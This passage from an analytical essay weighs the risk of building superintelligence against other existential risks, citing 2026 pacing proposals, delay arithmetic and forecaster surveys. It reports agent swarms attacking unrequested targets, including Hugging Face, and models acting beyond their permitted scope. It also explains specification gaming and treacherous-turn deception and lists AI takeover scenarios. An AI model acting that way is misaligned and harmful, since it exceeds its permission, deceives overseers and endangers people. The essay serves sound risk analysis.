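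The first simplification biases the result toward speed. If AI removes only a share *f* of the background hazard, a year without it adds *f*δ of avoidable risk instead of δ, because humanity would face the rest even with AI. If *f* is one half, the acceptable risk in the 1% example falls to about 0.5%.

The yearly test can also give the wrong answer. If researchers expect a breakthrough in five years, waiting one year may gain nothing while waiting six gains a lot, so developers have to compare plans over many years, not just the next one. As in the earlier thousand-year example, a background hazard that never goes away eventually makes even a very dangerous launch worthwhile.

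### Why a threatened government would launch sooner

A government that fears for its own survival will use its own hazard rate, not humanity's. A nuclear war could destroy a country without ending humanity, so the government might put the yearly chance of its own destruction at 1% when the existential risk to everyone is 0.1%. With λ at 10%, it would launch at an AI risk of 9.1%, about 22 years before the best date for humanity as a whole. It could do so without being reckless or mistaken about the danger, because that is the best date given its own hazard rate.

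This creates a problem for safety researchers who publish their work. Suppose AI risk is 12%, too high for this government to launch, and a new technique cuts it to 8%, so the government launches at once. Whether publishing the technique made humanity less safe depends on what would have happened without it. If AI risk had been falling steadily anyway, the government would have launched about three years later at 9.1%, so the technique helped slightly. But if a treaty was about to make everyone wait until AI risk reached 1%, publication led the government to launch at 8% risk instead of 1%.

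So safety research lowers total risk most reliably when something other than fear of the technology restrains the people who might launch it.

### What happens with McAleese's numbers

McAleese tried to quantify the trade-off in each year of delay. He guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. He thought the risk might be 90% or more with no alignment research at all, while Ord's estimate of 10% for the century assumed a serious effort still to come, so he chose a figure in between. He then guessed that each year of research would lower AI risk by one percentage point, which implies that the whole problem would take about 50 years to solve.

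He compared this with the yearly state risk of about 0.003%, which is roughly 300 times smaller. He concluded that if state risks were the only other danger, humanity could delay superintelligence by 1,000 years without accumulating much risk from them.

The step risks of other new technologies made him less sure. He put them at about 8% for the century, close to the 10% for AI, and suggested that speeding up AI might reduce total risk if these other risks turned out to be larger than AI risk or were growing. But the best timing depends on how much each risk would change during the wait, not on the two totals. Spread evenly, 8% a century is about 0.08% a year, far below the one percentage point a year he credited to safety research. Waiting would still be safer if he had overestimated that yearly progress tenfold, though by much less.

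Step risks could still matter if one were about to arrive. Suppose a new weapon with a 3% step risk is due next year. If AI risk is 50% and falling by a percentage point a year, humanity does better to face the weapon first and keep working on AI safety for decades. If AI risk is already down to 2%, it is better to launch AI before the weapon arrives. The case for building AI first therefore applies mainly when AI is already fairly safe.

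McAleese's assumption that AI risk falls in a straight line is hard to defend. It implies that going from 50% to 49% takes as long as going from 2% to 1%, although researchers usually solve the easier problems first. He expected growing numbers of researchers, and better knowledge of what the first superintelligence would look like, to offset those diminishing returns. If AI risk instead fell by 2% of its current level each year, it would still drop by one percentage point in the first year, but by less each year after that. With a background hazard rate of 0.08%, humanity would then wait about 128 years and launch at an AI risk of 3.8%, compared with 50 years and almost zero risk on the straight line. His inputs favour waiting now in both cases.

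All of these inputs are guesses, and the starting AI risk and its yearly fall are the weakest. Nobody has observed AI risk falling from one year to the next, and λ could be negative in a year when companies make their systems more powerful faster than they learn to control them.

### Changing the order without hurrying

Humanity could get AI before other dangerous technologies by building AI early or by slowing the others down. McAleese draws the second option from differential technological development, Bostrom's principle of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones.

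In the earlier example with nanotechnology, the total risk was 10% with AI first and 14.5% with nanotechnology first. Suppose governments instead hold nanotechnology back for ten years and safety research cuts AI risk from 10% to 5% in that time. Even with a background hazard of 0.08% a year during the wait, the total risk is about 5.8%.

McAleese would delay AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology together, while funding AI safety and biosafety research. The delay is hard to coordinate because everyone able to build a dangerous technology has to hold back, and a single group that thinks the benefits outweigh the risks can build it anyway. Developing protection is easier because a country can work on a vaccine or a better detection system without waiting for anyone else.

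McAleese thought another year of AI delay might be worthwhile even if governments could not slow the other technologies, since AI was probably the largest step risk. He did not extend this argument to delays of centuries, because the yearly gains from safety research would shrink while some other dangerous technology might appear at any time. He mostly recommended work that would help whichever technology came first, such as AI safety research, reducing the other existential risks, and keeping peace between the major powers.

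### Protection without superintelligence

Some protection needs no AI. Sewage testing, for example, can give warning of a new pathogen, whether it came from an animal, a terrorist or a laboratory accident. Better ventilation and stocks of protective equipment also work against diseases that doctors cannot yet identify.

Narrow AI, which is built for one kind of task, could add to this by checking orders for synthetic DNA against known dangerous sequences, or by finding flaws in the software of power grids before attackers do. A system that can do only one of these tasks has no way to take over the world. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, calls a broader version of the idea defensive acceleration, which means continuing to develop technology quickly but favouring the kinds that make defence easier than attack. Researchers at Forethought, which studies the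 transition to advanced AI, have argued for speeding up AI tools that help people manage existential risks, including tools for forecasting and for reaching agreements.

Under the timing rule, protection of this kind favors a later launch, because each year of waiting adds less risk. In the earlier case, with a hazard rate of 0.1%, a λ of 10% and a starting AI risk of 10%, halving the hazard rate to 0.05% lowers the acceptable AI risk at launch from about 1% to 0.5% and delays the best launch date by about seven years. Total risk falls from 3.3% to about 2%. Other protection may also lower AI risk directly, because a world that detects new pathogens quickly and is hard to hack is harder for a misaligned AI to attack.

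It is less clear how much protection narrow tools can provide. Many of the AI systems now useful for defence are general ones, and the companies that make them cite defence as a reason to continue. In a November 2026 essay, OpenAI listed cyber defence among the benefits of building smarter AI, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). If good defence requires ever more capable general models, a society cannot get that protection without moving closer to superintelligence. A compromise is to use existing models for defence and delay only their successors. Narrow tools also offer little help against weapons nobody has imagined yet.

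### The "extra year or two"

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs the leading AI company Anthropic, made a version of the case for waiting. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that companies should slow the improvement of their models so that safety work has time to keep up. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, which could outrun people's ability to understand the results. The second was that, during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own) had launched cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack.

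Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He compared studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he thought researchers could learn a great deal from the models, and that even "an extra year or two" before they reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

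Suppose AI risk is 10% and the background hazard rate is 0.08% a year. Humanity survives a two-year delay with probability 0.9992², or about 99.84%. For the delay to pay, AI risk afterwards must be low enough that

(1 − *q*) × 0.9984 > 0.90

so *q* has to be below about 9.86%. The delay is worthwhile if it cuts AI risk by more than about 0.14 percentage points. If AI would remove only half of the background risk, 0.07 points is enough.

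The delay is supposed to reduce AI risk "greatly", but even with a background hazard of 1% a year, a two-year delay would need to cut AI risk by only about 1.8 percentage points, from 10% to 8.2%, to avoid raising total risk. If those two years of work halved AI risk to 5%, waiting would lower total risk unless the background hazard were above about 2.7% a year. At that rate, humanity would have only about a 7% chance of surviving a century without AI.

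The numbers do not fit Amodei's proposal exactly. He was writing about a delay before critical capabilities, which may come well before superintelligence. He also described a more capable swarm, within 6 to 12 months, taking over the internet and causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is far short of extinction. Still, given these numbers, background existential risk is a weak reason to refuse a delay of this length.

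It was not one of Amodei's reasons either. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, called a stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He wanted companies to slow down without stopping. He also rejected the view that building AI is like throwing dice, with a fixed probability of disaster, because the choices of developers and governments change that probability. In the notation above, *q* depends on how people use the time as well as how much they have.

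The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that good practice can make the risks very small. The objection matters for how long to delay. If the remaining problem is mostly careful engineering, a year or two might remove most of the risk. But two years might remove little if it is an unsolved scientific problem, and the timing rule would then favour a much longer wait.

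### How much delay the 2026 measures would bring

With the second essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic would begin pretraining its next model in January instead of November. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The company wanted to use the delay, which would last six weeks or more, to align the model better and make it harder to steal. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving over 100 more, while smaller research projects continued.

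Anthropic also promised to try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. During that time it may still use the model for safety and security research, once it has found the model safe for internal use, so the rule is a small case of differential technological development inside one company. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend that period.

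Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated the effects of these measures in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). In his median projection, a 60-to-90-day wait, applied from January 2027 to every improvement in the models, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. A 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks. The six-week pretraining delay would set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime, though he thought his model slightly underestimated this effect. He was highly uncertain about the projections for the 60-to-90-day wait.

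The table applies the timing rule to these delays, again with an AI risk of 10% and a background hazard of 0.08% a year.

| Delay to dangerous AI | Example | Fall in AI risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 days | Six-week pretraining delay | 0.0005 percentage points |
| 2 weeks | 14-day waiting period | 0.003 points |
| 2 months | 60-to-90-day waiting period | 0.01 points |
| 2 years | Amodei's "extra year or two" | 0.14 points |
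| 10 years | A long international slowdown | 0.7 points |

The short delays add almost no background risk, but they may not lower AI risk much either. Lifland supported the waiting period but wanted it to be longer. He thought that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even with AI helping the research. He also thought companies should pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States sought a deal with China.

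Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was harsher about the 14 days. He compared Amodei's offer to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when the driver needs to stop. He supposed that AI might need six more generations once recursive self-improvement takes off, in which case the 14-day waits would add up to 12 weeks.

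### Whether competition makes delay unworkable

The timing rule describes one decision-maker choosing one launch date. In practice, many companies and several governments are building AI, and humanity faces the risk when the first of them launches. If a rival will launch in a year regardless of what others do, a company that waits two years delays the danger by at most one year.

Suppose two countries can each launch an advanced AI now with a 10% existential risk, or wait two years and launch with a 5% risk. If both wait, the risk is 5%. If only one waits, the other launches at 10%, so the country that waited faces the higher risk and also loses the race. Each has a good reason to wait only if it trusts the other to wait too, and perhaps not even then if it cares enough about winning. A delay by one side can also increase the risk, as when a careful company holds back an AI with a 10% risk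 and a careless one launches an AI with a 20% risk instead.

In *The Suicide Region*, Tan notes that standard investment theory predicts people facing great uncertainty will delay, yet the United States and China are accelerating their AI investment while acknowledging that it could lead to a global catastrophe. Tan models the race as a preemption game, in which each side moves early because it fears the other will move first.

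The size of the lead limits how long one side can delay alone. Amodei said the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If that is right, a two-year delay by American companies alone would last longer than their lead. To lengthen the lead, Amodei has backed restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and stronger protection against model theft, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported. If China refused a deal and was determined to race, Lifland would resume development, but as slowly as possible without losing.

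The first political signs were poor. Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the September call to slow down, and that China's *Global Times* newspaper described it as an attempt to curb Chinese AI. By November, though, Amodei had welcomed a White House move to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline is far from an agreement on delay, but the two governments would need such a channel if they wanted an agreement.

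Companies have shown that they can hold back for weeks despite competition. OpenAI said it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). It also said it often makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards, and called for shared ones. Meanwhile, Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, as Freedom Bunker noted. Nobody has yet shown that a company can keep up a pause for years while its rivals continue.

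Shared delays also need outsiders who can check them. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The company had also mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, before its shares began trading on 19 November. Its executives therefore had a financial interest in how investors saw its safety record, though false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. Amodei's first proposal, outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's, would help, and Anthropic says it has started working with them.

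Competition is a strong objection to a long delay by one company or country, but a delay agreed by all the leading developers might still lower total risk.

### What happens to the technology during a delay

The two-year calculation also leaves out hardware progress during the delay. If chipmakers keep improving their products while AI companies wait, more groups will be able to afford to build a superintelligence when the delay ends. McAleese worried that small teams might have no safety staff, and that regulators would find many small projects harder to watch than a few large ones. In his worst case, anyone could build a superintelligence on a personal computer, and what was meant to be a one-time step risk would become a lasting state risk.

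Slowing hardware progress as well would avoid this, but McAleese expected chipmakers to resist, and thought it more feasible to let only organisations that take safety seriously use large amounts of computing power. If the large AI companies instead bought so much hardware that none of it lay idle, the number of developers would stay small, but superintelligence would come sooner.

A badly designed pause can fail in other ways. If it comes too early, researchers spend it studying systems that have little in common with the dangerous ones. Amodei made this complaint about the 2023 proposal. If it covers large training runs but not research on better methods, companies can save up improvements and apply them all at once when the pause ends. The next model would then be a bigger jump from anything that safety researchers had studied, and AI risk could be higher after the pause than before it.

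## The case that AI adds more danger than it removes

Arguments about the best date for building advanced AI assume that at some point it will remove more danger than it adds. Other researchers think it would add more than it removes at any foreseeable date. In terms of the break-even rule, they believe that the AI risk *q* is very large, that *f*, the share of other danger that AI removes, is small or negative, or both. Advanced AI also creates new ways for catastrophe to happen, and its protection has to offset these before it lowers humanity's total risk.

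### Losing control of the AI

Yudkowsky and Soares trace the main danger to the way companies make AI. Engineers train an AI on huge amounts of data and reward it for good results rather than writing its goals into it, so the drives it acquires may match their intentions only loosely. In *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that growing a superintelligence this way goes wrong by default. They write in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* that if people rush, the most likely outcome is that the AI consumes the Earth's resources in pursuit of some goal and wipes out humanity in the process. It could do this without hating anyone, because almost any large goal is easier to reach with more energy and materials, which people also need.

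*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a chapter of an AI safety textbook, describes two ways training can go wrong. In specification gaming, an AI scores well by following the letter of its instructions while defeating their purpose. In a treacherous turn, an AI appears aligned during training and reveals other priorities once it is powerful enough to act on them. The second is harder to guard against, because an AI that is hiding its priorities passes the same tests as a safe one.

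In *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, Yampolskiy goes further and claims that the control problem has no solution. He argues that controlling a superintelligence would require people to explain its choices, predict them and verify the explanations, which they cannot do even for today's systems. He adds that people could not predict a superintelligence's specific actions even if they knew its ultimate goals. But a weak chess player who cannot predict a grandmaster's moves can still predict who will win. Knowing that a system has good goals might likewise be enough, without predicting each step. If Yampolskiy is right, though, safety research will never make AI safe enough, so there is no point in waiting for a better launch date.

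Yudkowsky and Soares are less absolute. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky writes that he and Soares would think it a great tragedy if humanity never created minds smarter than its own. They don't ask for mathematical proof of safety, and they approve of society taking justified risks. They compare AI to a car heading for a cliff rather than one with faulty seat belts. So they disagree with the optimists mostly about the size of *q*, and anyone who accepted their estimate would reach their conclusion using the optimists' arithmetic.

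### What AI agents did in 2026

Amodei wanted slower progress partly because, during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic has also disclosed cases of its own models acting outside their permitted scope.

These incidents show that capable agents sometimes take harmful actions that nobody requested, and that many of them can do so at once. Both could contribute to a loss of control. The incidents do not show that the agents wanted power or meant to hurt people. An agent might attack the wrong target because that helps it score well, which would be specification gaming rather than a treacherous turn. The attack on Hugging Face also happened during a test, so it is weak evidence about what the same models do in ordinary work.

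How much these incidents should change an estimate of AI risk depends on how surprising they are. Someone who put the risk at 10%, and judged such incidents twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't, should raise their estimate to about 18%. Someone who expected immature agents to misbehave in tests whether or not AI eventually turns out safe should hardly change theirs.

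Optimists can also welcome the incidents as early failures that people survived and can learn from, but the lessons help only if people act on them. On the *If Anyone Builds It* website, Yudkowsky and Soares reject waiting to see what happens, because nobody knows where the critical thresholds are. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* considers possible alarms, such as a pandemic caused by AI or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and finds it quite plausible that none will lead to an adequate response. The response in 2026 was mixed. OpenAI paused some training and Amodei called for slower progress, but companies kept releasing more capable models.

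### Power that people cannot take back

AI could also cause an existential catastrophe while doing what its owners want. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and officials, who might refuse orders or join a revolt. If AI did their jobs, a small group could hold power without anyone else's cooperation. Grey and Segerie count a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove among the existential risks from AI. Better alignment would not prevent such a regime, and could help it by making its AI follow orders more reliably.

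Humans could slowly lose control of the large systems they depend on, such as politics, the economy and culture, without anyone seizing power. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) call this gradual disempowerment. One reason to expect it is that governments and companies look after people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and customers. If machines filled those roles, governments and companies would have less reason to do so. Each step might be profitable or popular, so there might never be an obvious moment to stop.

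*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Critch, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Tsimerman, a mathematician at Toronto, shows what some of these routes might look like. It covers only omnicide, the killing of all or almost all humans, so it excludes permanent dictatorship over living people and extinction through falling birth rates.

They first ask whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, whether the intention belonged to a state, another institution, a few individuals or the AI itself. A plan to kill only some people counts as intentional omnicide if almost everyone dies as a result. A case that fits several categories goes into whichever comes first in the table below. The last column shows whether an AI that faithfully obeyed its owners would have prevented the disaster.

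| Who intends to kill | What happens in Critch and Tsimerman's scenario | Would obedient AI prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Machines come to dominate the economy and politics, solar panels replace farmland, and most people starve | Not reliably, because owners seeking profit could make the same choices |
| A state | Drone fleets with automatic rules for retaliation turn border clashes into a world war | No |
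| An institution | A robotics company fighting governments releases a pathogen and keeps the vaccine for its staff | No |
| A few individuals | Terrorists rehearse an attack on humanity in simulated worlds, then carry it out | No |
| The AI | A social media AI obtains a copy of a more general AI, and together they take over and later use people as raw material | Yes |

Critch and Tsimerman wrote these stories to answer people who ask how AI could kill everyone, and they give no probabilities for them. But only the last story clearly requires an AI that disobeys, so anyone who argues that aligned AI would protect humanity has to explain who the AI would be aligned with and what would stop that person or group from misusing it.

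Under the first section's accounting, the terrorists' attack counts as background risk and lowers *f*, while the machine economy and the AI takeover count toward *q*.

Defenders of AI can reply that a superintelligence working for humanity as a whole could stop the company and the terrorists too. But it would need enormous power over what people do. Critch and Tsimerman point out that preventing omnicide requires someone, or many people together, to have the power to do so. If one group held all that power, it could also impose the permanent dictatorship that their taxonomy leaves out.

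### A benefit that depends on success

Critics argue that the benefits optimists expect from superintelligence, such as help against pandemics and war, depend on alignment succeeding. Some people want to hurry because the sick and the old will die waiting for cures, but Yudkowsky answers that a misaligned superintelligence would kill those same people. He and Soares don't accept that the only options are to build superintelligence now or never. They would take the time to build it properly, and meanwhile look for cures with ordinary research and narrow AI.

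That is their closest answer to the claim that humanity needs AI against other threats, and it concerns ageing and disease. It also applies fairly well to pandemics, because better ventilation and sewage testing do not need a superintelligence. But the alternatives they recommend, such as gene therapy, cancer vaccines and brain preservation, would do nothing against weapons that nobody has invented yet.

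The critics' point about probability is correct, but the break-even rule already counts the protection only in cases where people survive the AI. Removing nine tenths of an 8% background risk lowers total risk by 7.2 percentage points if AI risk is held at zero, 5.8 points if it is held at 20%, and less than half a point if it is held at 95%. So the condition that people survive the AI makes little difference until AI risk is high, and by then that risk alone is enough to show that AI adds more danger than it removes.

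A more damaging version of the argument concerns futures in which AI neither destroys humanity nor protects it. An AI might be safe but too weak to stop a determined terrorist, or its owners might use it only to make money. Suppose the risk from AI is 5% and the background risk is 8%. If AI removes nine tenths of the background risk whenever it does not cause a catastrophe, the total risk is about 5.8%, lower than the 8% without AI. If it does this in only half of those futures and removes nothing in the rest, *f*, the average share of background risk removed, falls to 45% and the total rises to about 9.2%, even though alignment succeeds just as often.

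*What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025) finds too little reason to believe that a superintelligence able to solve major human problems is close enough to justify accepting worse climate change in the short term in order to reach it. Some people argue for this trade because they expect the superintelligence to then solve climate change. AI has advanced quickly since the paper appeared, so the doubt about timing is weaker than it was. But the trade still accepts a fairly certain harm for an uncertain benefit, which depends on both the superintelligence arriving and its solution working.

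Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives the optimists their best answer. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering dangerous surgery, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, where a player takes a deadly risk for no good reason. The surgery might kill the patient, but it may still be the right choice because the disease will kill them otherwise. On this view, humanity has no safe option, because going without superintelligence leaves it exposed to other dangers, which Bostrom expects to grow as new technologies appear.

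The analogy fits individual people better than it fits humanity. Everyone alive today will die unless medicine changes, but nothing makes human extinction certain this century. A patient with an 8% chance of dying from the disease would be foolish to accept a 20% chance of dying in surgery. In his paper, Bostrom deliberately takes the point of view of people who already exist, most of whom will die of ageing within decades. His argument can therefore support accepting a high AI risk, but it gives much less support to the claim that AI lowers humanity's total existential risk.

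### The years before protection arrives

Even if superintelligence would eventually make people safe, weaker AI systems come first. They could spread the ability to make weapons before any system can guard against those weapons.

Bostrom concedes much of this about the period around the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. By then, specialised systems might let more people make new and deadlier bioweapons or control vast swarms of drones. AI might also destabilise politics, or raise the stakes between countries enough to set off a major war. The benefits would take longer, because new medicines have to pass clinical trials and then reach billions of people. He concludes that if global mortality changes dramatically then, it is more likely to rise than to fall. He means deaths in general, most of which would come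 from events far short of extinction.

A rough calculation shows when such an interval would cancel the benefits of AI. The table assumes an AI risk of 5% and a normal background hazard of 0.1% a year, or 9.5% over a century without advanced AI. It also assumes that a superintelligence arrives at the end of the interval and, if it does not cause a catastrophe, removes all the remaining danger for the rest of the century.

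| Background hazard during the interval | Total risk if it lasts 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year (no change) | 5.2% | 5.5% | 5.9% |
| 0.5% a year | 5.9% | 7.4% | 9.6% |
| 1% a year | 6.9% | 9.7% | 14.1% |
| 2% a year | 8.8% | 14.1% | 22.4% |

A short interval does little damage even if the hazard rate is ten times the normal one. But five years at that rate cancels the benefit of AI, as does a decade at five times the normal rate. AI therefore adds more danger than it removes only if the interval is long or very dangerous. If protection afterwards is less complete, a shorter or less dangerous interval would be enough.

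Bostrom reaches the opposite conclusion to the critics, reasoning that if the world is more dangerous once AGI is possible, people should not spend long at that stage. Yet in one of his models, where mortality doubles when AGI becomes available, the best pause is only modestly shorter. Hurrying would also sacrifice valuable research time, because he expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI-capable systems exist, when researchers can study the real system instead of its weaker predecessors. He expects this burst of progress to last weeks to months, followed by about another year of fairly fast work. Waiting may therefore be most useful when it is also most dangerous, and in his models, a short pause is usually best.

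Yudkowsky and Soares want to avoid the interval altogether. In *Resources for Chapter 13*, they call for a long global ban on advanced AI development. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, they explain that such a ban need not take away today's chatbots or self-driving cars. That makes the ban easier for the public to accept, but it would also leave existing abilities available. If today's models can already help people make weapons of mass destruction, the ban would keep humanity in the interval with no superintelligence at the end of it. The ban would keep humanity out of the interval only if those abilities have not yet been developed.

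They admit that it could not do so for ever. According to *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, researchers would probably find much cheaper ways to build AI in time, or somebody would evade the rules, so humanity needs another way out. They suggest using biotechnology to make people more intelligent, so that they can solve alignment before the ban fails. The alternative they offer is therefore a superintelligence that arrives much later and, if the plan works, is much safer. Theirs is an extreme form of the case for waiting, and it has the same main drawback of decades of exposure to every other danger.

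### AI as a risk factor

AI far less capable than a superintelligence could still make other catastrophes more likely. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argue that systems already in use or possible within a decade might raise existential risk by changing who holds power and what information people can trust.

The first example is rivalry between states. American fears that China will overtake the United States in AI could feed an arms race, whether or not they are justified. A race could discourage safety precautions, encourage autonomous weapons and make international agreements harder to reach, including those about other dangers. It could also make war between the two countries more likely and divert money and attention from work on other existential risks.

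Technology companies may also become too powerful for governments to regulate. When Australia proposed in 2021 that platforms should pay for the news they carry, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine. They eventually reached an agreement with the government, but a government that struggles to pass a law about news payments may find it even harder to impose strict rules on dangerous AI. Face and voice recognition and predictive policing also give states more power over their citizens, which could make a repressive government harder to remove.

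Grey and Segerie add that competition, accidents, corporate indifference and failures of cooperation make every AI danger worse. They cite a summer 2025 index of AI companies in which no company scored above a D for existential safety planning, although several expected to build AGI within the decade.

All of this makes it plausible that AI raises some background risks, but it does not show by how much. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen present their claim as a hypothesis, allow that AI could also be a powerful tool for dealing with existential risks, and do not try to estimate the net effect. Ord's estimate about war gives a rough idea of the scale. If ruling out great-power war would remove a tenth of the century's existential risk, doubling the chance of such a war might add about as much, which is one percentage point if the total risk is 10%. If the background risk is 8%, AI would have to remove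 an eighth of it to offset that increase.

Optimists reply that the same influence can also reduce the danger. Bostrom expects an aligned superintelligence to advise leaders on the likely consequences of their decisions, help countries coordinate to avoid war, and counter new bioweapons. Optimists can also point out that many of the harms Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe come from AI that already exists. Declining to build superintelligence would not undo the surveillance or shrink the technology companies, so humanity would still face that added danger, but without the protection a superintelligence would provide.

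This reply works less well for the arms race, because the rivals are racing to build more powerful AI. An agreement to stop would remove much of their reason to race, while trying to reach the protective stage quickly would intensify the race just when mistakes would do the most harm. The race is unlikely to end without such an agreement. According to Lawfare's summary, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that companies have strong financial reasons to build superintelligence, that AI that automates research could speed them up, and that no law of physics rules it out.

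## How large the other risks are

The argument holds only if the other risks are large compared with the risk from AI. By the break-even rule, even an AI that removes every other danger makes humanity safer only if its own risk is smaller than the combined risk from those dangers.

Nobody can measure either risk directly, because no existential catastrophe has happened yet. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* calls this kind of estimate speculative and dependent on new methods. A few estimates come from long natural records, but most come from asking people what they think.

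### Natural dangers

The evidence is best for natural dangers, which humanity has always faced. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues (2019), whom Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite, used the record of large natural catastrophes and the survival of other mammal species to estimate humanity's natural hazard rate. They put it below 1 in 870,000 a year, which is at most about 0.011% (1 in 8,700) a century.

A species that faced a high natural risk of extinction would probably not have lasted as long as ours. If that risk were 1% a century, humans would have had about a two-in-a-billion chance of surviving for 200,000 years. Our own survival could mislead us, because nobody would be here to study the question if we had died out. The record of other species is therefore a useful check.

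Other estimates are similarly low. According to McAleese, Ord put the total risk from asteroids, volcanoes and other natural hazards at about 1 in 10,000 a century. Broad and Metz reported in September 2026 that NASA puts the risk of an asteroid threatening human existence this century at essentially zero (*AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process that?*).

If nature were the only other danger, AI would make humanity safer only if its own risk were below about 1 in 8,700. Few people who worry about AI put its risk near that low. The case for AI therefore depends on dangers that people create, which have a much shorter historical record.

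### Estimates from surveys and from Ord

The 2015 model of faster AI progress used a 19% chance of extinction by 2100 and a 5% chance of extinction caused by AI. Both figures came from an informal conference survey reported in Sandberg and Bostrom's *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008).

The best-known estimates come from Ord's *The Precipice*. He put the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years, including catastrophes that leave survivors, at 1 in 6, with AI at 1 in 10 and engineered pandemics at 1 in 30. He warns readers not to treat the numbers as precise, because they are meant only to show "the right order of magnitude" (quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*).

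In his February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord thought the risk from climate change had fallen and that from nuclear war had risen, while some changes had raised the risks from pandemics and AI and others had lowered them. He gave no new numbers. None of the risks had moved far enough to change his earlier figures, which he had mostly rounded to the nearest factor of ten.

The most careful group estimate comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its participants were 89 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-range predictions, and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other subjects. They wrote down their reasons, discussed them in teams and revised their forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses these forecasts as its "gold standard" for future biological catastrophes,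 while accepting that they may be wrong.

The table compares Ord's figures with the tournament's medians. The tournament counted a fall in the world's population to below 5,000 as extinction.

| Cause | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Experts: extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 0.01% | 1% |
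| Natural pathogens | 0.01% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Climate change and other environmental damage | 0.2% | No separate figure | No separate figure |
| Unforeseen and other human-made dangers | 5.3% | No separate figure | No separate figure |
| All causes | 16.7% | 1% | 6% |

The experts' AI figure comes from AI experts, and their pathogen figures from experts on biological risk. Their estimate for engineered pathogens is a hundred times the superforecasters'. Ord thought engineered pandemics were about 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe, whereas the superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction.

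### Whom to believe

The superforecasters have the better record, but mostly on political and economic questions that resolved within about two years. Nobody knows whether that skill carries over to predicting extinction by 2100. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so they rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers. Those who did this well tended to give lower estimates of catastrophe. In the top fifth of each group, the median estimate for extinction from AI was 0.088% among superforecasters and 0.24% among AI experts.

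Rose Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the tournament's organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, cautions against reading too much into this. Superforecasters did better mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They are a small social group who often discuss forecasts with each other, so they may already know one another's opinions.

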